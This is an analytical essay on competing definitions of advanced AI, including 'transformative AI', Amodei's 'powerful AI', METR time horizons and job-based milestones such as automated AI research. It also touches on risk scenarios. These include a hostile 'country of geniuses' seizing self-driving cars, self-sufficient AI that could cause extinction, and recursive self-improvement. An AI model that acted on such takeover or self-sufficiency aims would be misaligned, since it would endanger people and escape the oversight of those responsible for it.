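This is a fair reply, but accepting it means giving up some of the term's advantage over "AGI". Anyone who applies the definition in advance still has to consider breadth and human level, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. To predict that a system would multiply growth by ten, a forecaster has to estimate how much of people's work it could take over, and how well it would do that work. Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages is explicitly a comparison with people.

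Karnofsky's rough definition also depends on adoption, so a government could prevent a system from being transformative by banning it, even though the system itself would be the same. Cotra's proviso assumes away slow or reluctant adoption, but it handles policy less well because policy affects what is profitable. If the law makes a hospital liable for every mistake by an AI doctor, the hospital may lose money by using one. It is not obvious whether a forecaster should count that law or imagine the economy without it, and the choice could determine whether a medical system helps to reach 30% growth.

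### Catastrophe without growth

An AI that killed everyone would not raise economic output, yet many people who use the term fear that outcome most. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* therefore objects that Cotra's version plays down effects other than growth. Her version would also exclude an AI that helped a dictatorship make itself permanent while the economy kept growing at 1% a year.

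Karnofsky's original wording handles these cases better. It refers to a transition without mentioning growth, and its detailed form explicitly includes surveillance and weapons. The same overview reports Cotra's answer that a model counts if people *could* use it to speed up growth tenfold, even if they use it for military advantage instead.

That answer covers a powerful general system in the wrong hands, but not a specialised system that could do enormous harm and has no productive use. Software that was good only at designing pathogens might kill millions, but it would fail the growth test however widely people were assumed to use it. Karnofsky's vaguer definition is better for anyone concerned with catastrophe, and Cotra's is better for making forecasts that others can check.

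### A system or a state of the world

One specialist quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* complains that people sometimes use "transformative AI" for a particular system and sometimes for a general state of affairs. The grammar makes this easy to do, since "When will we have transformative AI?" could refer to a product's release date or to the year the economy starts growing rapidly, and the two might be a decade apart.

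Filan suggested to Cotra that a definition that doesn't describe the program might leave researchers unsure what they are dealing with. Cotra agreed that the definition isn't concrete, but said it lets people point to what matters without arguing about whether AI will be one unified program or whether it can love. For strategy, she said, Open Philanthropy worked with more specific pictures, such as one model or a cluster of similar models that automates a great many tasks. Cotra also used "transformative model" when she meant a system, which would prevent much of the confusion if more people made the same distinction.

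The distinction between the term and "AGI" has also blurred. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report for putting the median date for AGI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett replied that the report was about transformative AI, which had a specific and very demanding definition, and that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for it. Part of the dispute was over what Cotra had forecast, though Yudkowsky and Barnett may well disagree about the future too.

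### How economists revived the term

Before ChatGPT, "transformative AI" was used mostly by specialists in extreme risks. In 2023, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommended against using it with general audiences because it was jargon. The term then spread to economists, who were used to judging technologies by their effects and were less interested in whether a machine was truly intelligent.

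The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, started from Karnofsky's definition and added that the transition would be much faster than the earlier revolutions. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists, held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) set out nine "Grand Challenges" for research. They include standard economic topics, such as growth, innovation and income distribution, and less usual ones, such as safety risks, human well-being and who holds decision-making power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the three economists argued that institutions and economic models were struggling to keep pace with AI.

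Growth is only one item on that list, and it belongs there only if "transformative AI" describes what the AI can do and leaves its economic effects to be discovered. If the term meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, nobody would need to research whether it would affect growth.

Some economists use "transformative AI" to mean something close to AGI. The NBER's book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, collects 16 studies on how an economy would change if machines could think at least as well as people. Its introduction describes a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Korinek's own NBER article of the same name cites Sam Altman's prediction of superintelligence alongside Dario Amodei's expectation of transformative AI by 2027, although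 Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI".

The looser meaning suits policy work, where economists want to explore a scenario and don't need an exact threshold. Project Liberty's summary of *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*, a Stanford collection on the same theme, describes several such pieces. Agrawal and Joshua Gans treat transformative AI as a "genius supply shock", a sudden increase in the supply of very able workers. Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask how governments could pay for their response if AI displaces labour, and Betsey Stevenson asks what would happen to people's sense of purpose. All of these issues would matter whether growth was 8% or 30%.

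In 2026 the term is used in both its strict and loose senses. The published version of the research agenda came out that year, and Coefficient Giving calls its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", according to Longterm Wiki. People concerned with AI risk now often use the term to mean a type of system. *Pathways to short TAI timelines* asks whether AI could develop "transformative capabilities" by 2035, and the summary of Robert Wiblin's later interview with Cotra describes a plan to use "early transformative AI" to solve the problems that AI creates. The word "early" would make little sense if the term referred only to a completed economic transition.

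### The four test systems

AlphaFold 2 fails to qualify as transformative AI because its effect is too small, not because it is narrow. Karnofsky expressly allowed for AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science and is limited elsewhere. Predicting protein structures has changed part of biology, but nobody could plausibly credit it with a new industrial revolution or 30% growth. AlphaFold 2 might still be narrowly transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, if structural biology is a large enough domain to count, and it could be one component of a transformative collection like Drexler's.

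GPT-4 is far broader but just as clearly fails to meet the demanding definitions. Businesses could buy access to it from 2023, and the world economy kept growing at about 3% a year. Slow adoption explains some of that. But GPT-4 made too many mistakes to work unsupervised in most jobs, so it is hard to believe that using it wherever profitable would have multiplied growth by ten. It fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level better, as an early example of a technology that may come to rival electricity.

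GPT-6.2 Astra can't yet be classified as transformative or not, because it is so new that economic statistics won't show its effects for some time. Its jagged abilities are not an obstacle. Cotra's version of the term replaces the statistics with an estimate of how fast the economy would grow if every business used the model wherever that was profitable, but there seems to be no agreed way to make this estimate. Even complete knowledge of the model's abilities might therefore not be enough to classify it.

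The imagined system that can do any job done at a computer closely resembles Cotra's own example, which AISafety.info describes as a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. Cotra told Filan that such a virtual worker would be enough for a transformation if it was about as cheap and fast as a human one. The description of the imagined system doesn't mention cost. If an hour of its work cost more than an hour of a lawyer's, few firms would use it and growth might hardly change.

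The system also has no body. In 2016 a great many of the world's workers farmed, built, cooked or cleaned, so it might not be able to do the majority of full-time jobs. It has a better chance of doing the work that earns half of all wages, because computer work tends to pay more. Whether it would bring 30% growth depends on how much physical work, materials and energy would limit the economy once thinking was plentiful. If its owners kept it switched off, it could still be transformative by Cotra's definition, but not by Karnofsky's original one.

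## What does "powerful AI" describe?

"Powerful AI" describes a system by what it can do and leaves its effects on the economy as a separate question. Dario Amodei defined the term in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay discusses what could go right in the five to ten years after such a system arrives, so Amodei needed to define when that period would begin. He did not assume that the world would change at once, because cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and intelligence can't make up for the missing data on some scientific questions. Two people can therefore agree that a system is powerful AI and still disagree about whether it will bring 30% economic growth.

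### Six properties

Amodei had in mind a model, or perhaps several interacting models, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024 and with six properties.

| Property | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Met in mathematics, unclear or unmet elsewhere |
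| Interfaces | Using everything a remote worker can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people | Access largely met, skill unmet |
| Autonomy | Carrying out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asking for clarification when necessary | Met for some tasks of hours, unmet for weeks |
| No body | Controlling existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Met in principle, quality unclear |
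| Number and speed | Running as millions of copies, each about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | Number probably within reach, speed partly met |
| Cooperation | Copies that can work on separate tasks or together, as people do | Partly met |

The first two properties cover level and breadth, the two measures in the three-way scheme. The others are new, since the older scheme did not measure how fast a system works, how many copies its owner can run or how long it can work without supervision.

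Amodei dropped the word "general" but kept the idea, defining intelligence in a footnote as a "general problem-solving capability" that applies across diverse domains. He does not require the system to do physical work itself if it can operate a laboratory robot. His main example is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and then either runs them on robots or tells people which ones to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

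### Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, programming or engineering, so the comparison to Nobel Prize winners is loose. It still sets a clearly higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Google DeepMind's, for example, requires only that AI match people at most cognitive tasks. Amodei gives three examples of what powerful AI could do: prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.

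AI can now do the first of these. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis had appeared a month earlier. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Few mathematicians solve one such problem in a career, so the best systems plausibly exceed Amodei's standard in this field.

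The evidence from other fields is weaker. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and publishes separate scores by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These scores compare models with one another, not with Nobel laureates, but they show that the leader in one of Amodei's fields can trail in another.

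Judgement seems to be a more serious weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which the evaluation group METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. This is normal work for a METR researcher and does not require the ability of a Nobel laureate, but METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

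Progress across the fields Amodei lists has been uneven, probably because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a program but not with a novel or a choice of research direction. Amodei's list includes both kinds of work. He also doesn't say which other fields are "relevant", so nobody can tell whether a system has passed the bar in most of them.

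Current agents can already read, listen, browse the web and operate a computer, but the interface property also requires a system to do all of this with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Amodei's examples include directing experiments and making videos. Taken literally, this means that a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would still fail if the best human film editor were better at making videos.

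### Hours, days or weeks

The best-known evidence on autonomy is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates success to the human time:

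P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*.

A model's 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

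The horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in January 2026, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

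If that trend continued, the horizon would pass a 40-hour working week in about two months and a 160-hour working month in about nine. But this horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for an employee. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 40-hour tasks about 40% of the time and at 160-hour tasks about 14% of the time. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of less than seven hours.

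The exact numbers are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could actually be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

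Doublings also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Amodei's standard is a "smart employee", and the results from real workplaces are much less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure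 and 41 times Google's. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

This is less of a contradiction than Naam's title suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers had no more background than a new hire would. METR warns that real work is messier and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. Its horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but the workplace results are better evidence about Amodei's autonomy property. Judging by those results, AI is still far from handling tasks that take weeks.

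It is also unclear whether Amodei meant weeks of the system's time or of a person's. A task that takes a week for a system working at ten times human speed would take a person ten weeks. If the system worked at a hundred times human speed, a task that took it a week would take a person almost two years.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei sums up the six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Geniuses" refers to how capable each copy is, and "country" to the number of copies and their ability to divide work. He is comparing all the copies together with a nation, whereas AGI is usually defined by comparing one system with one person.

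The number of copies follows from the cost of training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. If the computers that trained a model in T seconds run it instead, they can produce

(6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T

tokens a second, whatever the size of the model. For an imaginary model trained on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days, that comes to about 10 million tokens a second. Amodei estimates that AI writes a page in roughly 20 seconds, or some 30 tokens a second, so these computers could run about 350,000 copies. They could run 3.5 million at a tenth of that speed. This leaves out many practical details, but it explains why a company that can afford to train such a model could also afford to run an enormous number of copies. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough for millions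 by about 2027.

Amodei based the speed of 10 to 100 times human on systems that already existed in 2024, so that part of the definition was arguably met from the start. However, that figure describes reading and writing. Whole tasks also involve waiting for programs to run and recovering from mistakes, so METR's "several times faster" is probably a better guide for them. Amodei allows for this by saying that the physical world or other software may slow the system down.

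Companies already run agents in large teams, but it is less clear whether these teams work together as well as people do. A million copies of one model also share its weaknesses. In a real country, someone who is bad at designing experiments can get help from a neighbour who is good at it. Amodei suggests that developers could train groups of copies for different jobs, which would help only if the training removed the weakness.

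Amodei used the same image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) to explain the dangers. He asked readers to imagine that in about 2027, 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that other people took. A national security adviser would want to know whether this country was hostile, who controlled it and what it would do to everyone else's jobs. The adviser couldn't learn any of this from the six properties, which cover abilities but not goals.

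Amodei argues that geniuses without bodies could still do a lot of harm, though he considers their lack of bodies the best counterargument. He points out that they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. People also get a great deal done through others they never meet.

### When only some of the properties hold

The list is easiest to apply to systems that fall far short of it. AlphaFold 2 fails on breadth, interfaces and autonomy. Amodei calls AlphaFold and a related system perhaps the most powerful existing examples of AI transforming biology, but he wants a system that does the biologist's whole job. GPT-4 as released in 2023 was fast and easy to copy, but was well below Nobel level and could not be relied on to do a long task unsupervised.

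GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. It has much of the breadth, most of the interfaces and some of the autonomy. If every property is necessary, neither it nor any other public model is powerful AI. But that reading would also exclude a system that ran most of the world's laboratories and made mediocre videos. The alternative is to require only most of the properties, but Amodei doesn't say how many are enough or whether autonomy matters more than speed. He was describing a system for an essay, and he acknowledged that people could disagree about the definition.

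The properties also come in degrees. A 27-hour horizon counts as "hours" and arguably as "days", while the workplace results barely reach "hours". The list is useful for describing a system with uneven abilities, but it can't settle whether that system counts as "powerful AI".

### How the term spread, and the dates attached to it

Anthropic used the term in its March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. The company told the government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition this time covered intellect, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical equipment, but left out the millions of copies and the speed. It also required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, a slightly lower standard than being smarter than they are.

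Amodei repeated the full definition in January 2026, but journalists mostly repeated the slogan "country of geniuses". Fortune (2026) led with the slogan and the threat to national security. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase as machines with Nobel-level genius in many sectors, which covers only the first property of his definition. Axios also wrote of Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face such a country within a year or two, but he saw only a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

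| When | Who | Forecast for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Could be as little as one to two years away |

Over those fifteen months Amodei's earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027. With a few weeks of 2026 left, no public model has all six properties. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, which gave 2026 only as the earliest possibility. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in 2025, which looks likely to prove too early, at least if the autonomy property means weeks of real work. Amodei was, if anything, too cautious about mathematics. In January 2026 he wrote that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems, and later that year AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

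Amodei has turned to the word "frontier" when writing about legislation. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes duties for "frontier" labs. A law that applied only to powerful AI would not bind anyone until AI had all six properties.

### Is it AGI renamed?

Amodei's term "powerful AI" sounds like a new name for AGI. After complaining about the term "AGI" in a footnote, he says he prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" because they express what he means "without the hype". Arena Magazine told its readers that others might call powerful AI "artificial general intelligence" or even "artificial superintelligence".

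The imagined system that can do any job done at a computer works as well as a competent professional, so it would count as AGI under many definitions, including Google DeepMind's. It would not be powerful AI, because it falls short of a Nobel Prize winner. Its description also doesn't specify its speed or the number of copies. If it ran as slowly as a person and its owner could afford only a thousand copies, it would fail those parts of the definition too.

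The better defence of the term is that people can check a list one item at a time. Someone who thinks powerful AI has arrived and someone who thinks it is ten years away can find that they agree about mathematics but disagree about autonomy, and then look at METR's horizons or OpenAI's records. A short review, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, does roughly this with a condensed list of five properties. It judges that the use of digital tools is well in progress and accepts the claim about speed in some domains, though not for real-time learning. It considers intelligence, autonomy and the coordination of many copies significant obstacles. It also criticises Amodei for omitting robust generalisation, abstraction and world models, meaning a system's internal picture of how things work. Critics can more easily propose a seventh property for a list than amend a one-sentence definition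 about "most cognitive tasks".

This defence is sound, but it supports Amodei's list of six properties, not the name "powerful AI". The list would have been just as easy to check under the heading "AGI". Without the list, "powerful AI" is vaguer than "AGI", because almost any impressive system is powerful in the everyday sense, and most people who hear the term will never see the six properties.

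## Can a named job or ability replace "AGI"?

Amodei never specified how many of his six properties a system needs to count as powerful AI. A definition with a single requirement avoids that problem. Several people and companies have proposed such definitions, usually by naming a job the system should be able to do or an ability it should have.

In a 2026 essay, Toner makes the general case for this approach. She sees two main uses for the term "AGI". Some people only mean that AI still has a lot of room to improve, and she suggests they say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or, if they want one word, "superintelligence". Others are predicting a phase change, a point after which the world works very differently. She advises them to name the milestone that would trigger the change and explain why.

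### Four milestones

Toner's first example is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and those build better ones still. The word "fully" matters. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. This calculation ignores other limits, such as a shortage of computing power, but OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own laboratory, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the bottlenecks.

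Her second example is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive job losses that workers never recover from. People who lose their jobs to machines have usually been able to retrain, but retraining stops helping if a machine can learn the new job just as quickly.

Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else. Cotra (2026) proposed this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* because she found arguments about whether AGI already exists unproductive. She imagines a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to cause human extinction. That is true only if the AI systems have to keep running afterwards.

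The last example is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should radically change how people treat it. A fairly weak system could in principle reach this milestone while a very capable one does not. It is also by far the hardest of the four to check, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

These milestones could easily arrive years apart. AI research happens mostly on computers and often produces results that a machine can score, which suits current models. Self-sufficient AI would also have to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra calls it a late milestone, though she thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. She suggests weaker versions that may be more useful for policy, based on how many people a given population of AI systems would need and whether those people would need expertise or could follow the AI's instructions.

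Concrete milestones also make it harder for people to accept a definition without absorbing it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose members expected that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can do, and that over the following ten it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she questioned this, they backed off and asked what AGI meant, although the moderator had already defined it. Toner recommends describing vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic measures because some of the people who have thought most about this believe huge transformations might not show up in economic figures.

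### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, coined "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage between existing AI and AGI. Suleyman (2023) argued in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* that chatbots had nearly passed the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in a typed conversation that it is human. In his replacement test, an AI system would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents.

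Suleyman's test needs no theory of intelligence, and he says he isn't trying to find out whether the machine is intelligent as such. The machine must do much more than give advice. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, compares the test with the "HustleGPT" experiment of March 2023, in which GPT-4 had a budget of $100 and relied on a person to carry out its plans.

Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a simple script that picked mutual funds might pass it. The script would be too slow, because $100,000 takes about 34 years to become $1 million at a return of 7% a year, and Suleyman allows only a few months. But he has since described the test more loosely. The version quoted in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) requires the money to be made "legally" but mentions neither a retail platform nor a deadline,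 so an investment script could pass it given enough time.

A program could turn $100,000 into $1 million by luck. If a hundred companies each had a program stake the money on a fair bet at nine to one, about ten would succeed. Selling products depends less on luck than gambling does, but one success would still be weak evidence of ability. Judges would need to see the same system succeed several times, and each success might attract competitors and make the next one harder.

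The test is also surprisingly hard for an intermediate stage. Very few competent professionals could multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a system might do most office jobs well and still fail. In July 2023 Suleyman thought a system might pass in as little as two years. In January 2026 he still called artificial capable intelligence the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

### The drop-in remote worker

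Employers would judge whether an AI counts as a "drop-in remote worker". A company would give the AI accounts, colleagues and assignments, as it would a new employee who works from home. Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the phrase in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which, according to Rose-Hulman's university slides *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), tried to ensure that AI much smarter than people would follow human intent.

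"Drop-in" is the demanding part of the term because the worker has to fit into the job as it already exists. Companies can get a lot out of even a mediocre agent if they reorganise the work around it. Hiring is a good test of whether a worker fits because employers lose money if they are wrong, but it is worse at separating ability from price, since a firm might hire a poor worker who costs almost nothing. The term also doesn't specify how many jobs the worker must be able to fill, and filling either a tenth or half of all remote jobs would be an enormous change.

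Naming a job still leaves room for judgement, as the play-money prediction market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* shows. The system only has to "roughly" match the one in Aschenbrenner's essay, and it counts even if a company only uses it internally. If Aschenbrenner says whether it has arrived, the market resolves according to his answer. Otherwise, the person who wrote the question decides. Traders at one point put the chance at 54%, but they were partly predicting how one of these two people would judge the system.

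Aschenbrenner was interested in remote workers largely because some of them could be AI researchers. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he argues that automating AI research alone could massively speed up progress, and that companies might eventually have enough computing power to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. On that view, the first job that matters is AI research, and a system could do it without being able to replace an accountant.

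Some critics dislike the comparison with an employee because it may encourage companies to build AI that acts more independently than the work requires. Drexler's collection of narrow services, for example, could do all of a remote worker's tasks without any part of it resembling a worker.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has gone furthest in using job titles as goals. In October 2025, the company said it was on track to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the second goal was set for March 2028.

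OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

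OpenAI didn't obviously cheat, but its definition would be easy to meet because it gives no success rate and doesn't limit how much direction a person may provide. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this much intervention is compatible with the claim, but it would also be compatible with a much weaker system.

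OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent's overnight run counts towards this figure even if it fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The success rates that OpenAI published in November are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

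| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported, these figures come from work that researchers wanted done. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The rates also fall as tasks get longer, so without help, agents probably complete fewer than a third of tasks that last a few days.

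The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If an assignment required one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would finish the assignment about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

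Any job is hard to use as a milestone because its tasks can change as AI improves. A sensible company will give AI systems the easy tasks first and leave people with the rest, so the job of research intern may change beyond recognition before any system can do the original version.

The 2028 goal is much more ambitious. According to Fortune (2026), an automated AI researcher could set its own research questions. But OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision, so reaching the goal might not amount to the full automation in Toner's example.

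Current agents seem to be weak at choosing good questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, says they perform poorly on open-ended research, but leaves open whether AI must overcome this before it can improve itself. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report also criticised the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

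Other companies measure the same kind of progress differently, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each announce an automated researcher and mean different things. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

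Outsiders can check such claims by measuring whether research is getting faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the finding is still better evidence than a company's opinion that its system can do a named job.

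OpenAI discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, in both pieces it published on September 6. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI." If he is right, the company has moved from a term for a kind of system to a term for a system's effect on the pace of research.

### Useful or adaptable

Amazon's term "useful general intelligence" describes an aim but provides no test for whether a system has achieved it. In the talk *Useful General Intelligence*, Perszyk (2025), a cognitive scientist at Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco, argued that AI should strengthen human judgement and agency instead of reproducing or replacing human intelligence. The demonstration used Nova Act, Amazon's tool for building agents that operate a web browser, to compare apartment listings and commute times.

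Reliable browser use would be a checkable ability, but Amazon didn't say how reliable an agent had to be or at how many tasks. Without those thresholds, GPT-4 arguably already counted as useful and general in 2023. The lab's head, David Luan, left after less than two years at Amazon (CRN, *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*). Amazon closed the San Francisco team in July 2026, though customers can still use Nova Act (see the page for Khandelwal (2026) in *Agents, codebases, and teams*).

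*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, proposes dropping the word "general". It argues that humans are specialists who seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. The two sides mostly disagree about what "general" means rather than about what people can do.

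The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal for AI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The system is judged by how quickly it learns new skills. This test has an advantage over a list of tasks, because developers can't pass it by preparing a system for each task in advance.

LeCun and his co-authors expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and evidence that training one model on conflicting tasks can make it worse at them. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt the best system for folding proteins will also be the best for folding laundry. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn,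 while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. They also accept that learning related tasks together can help.

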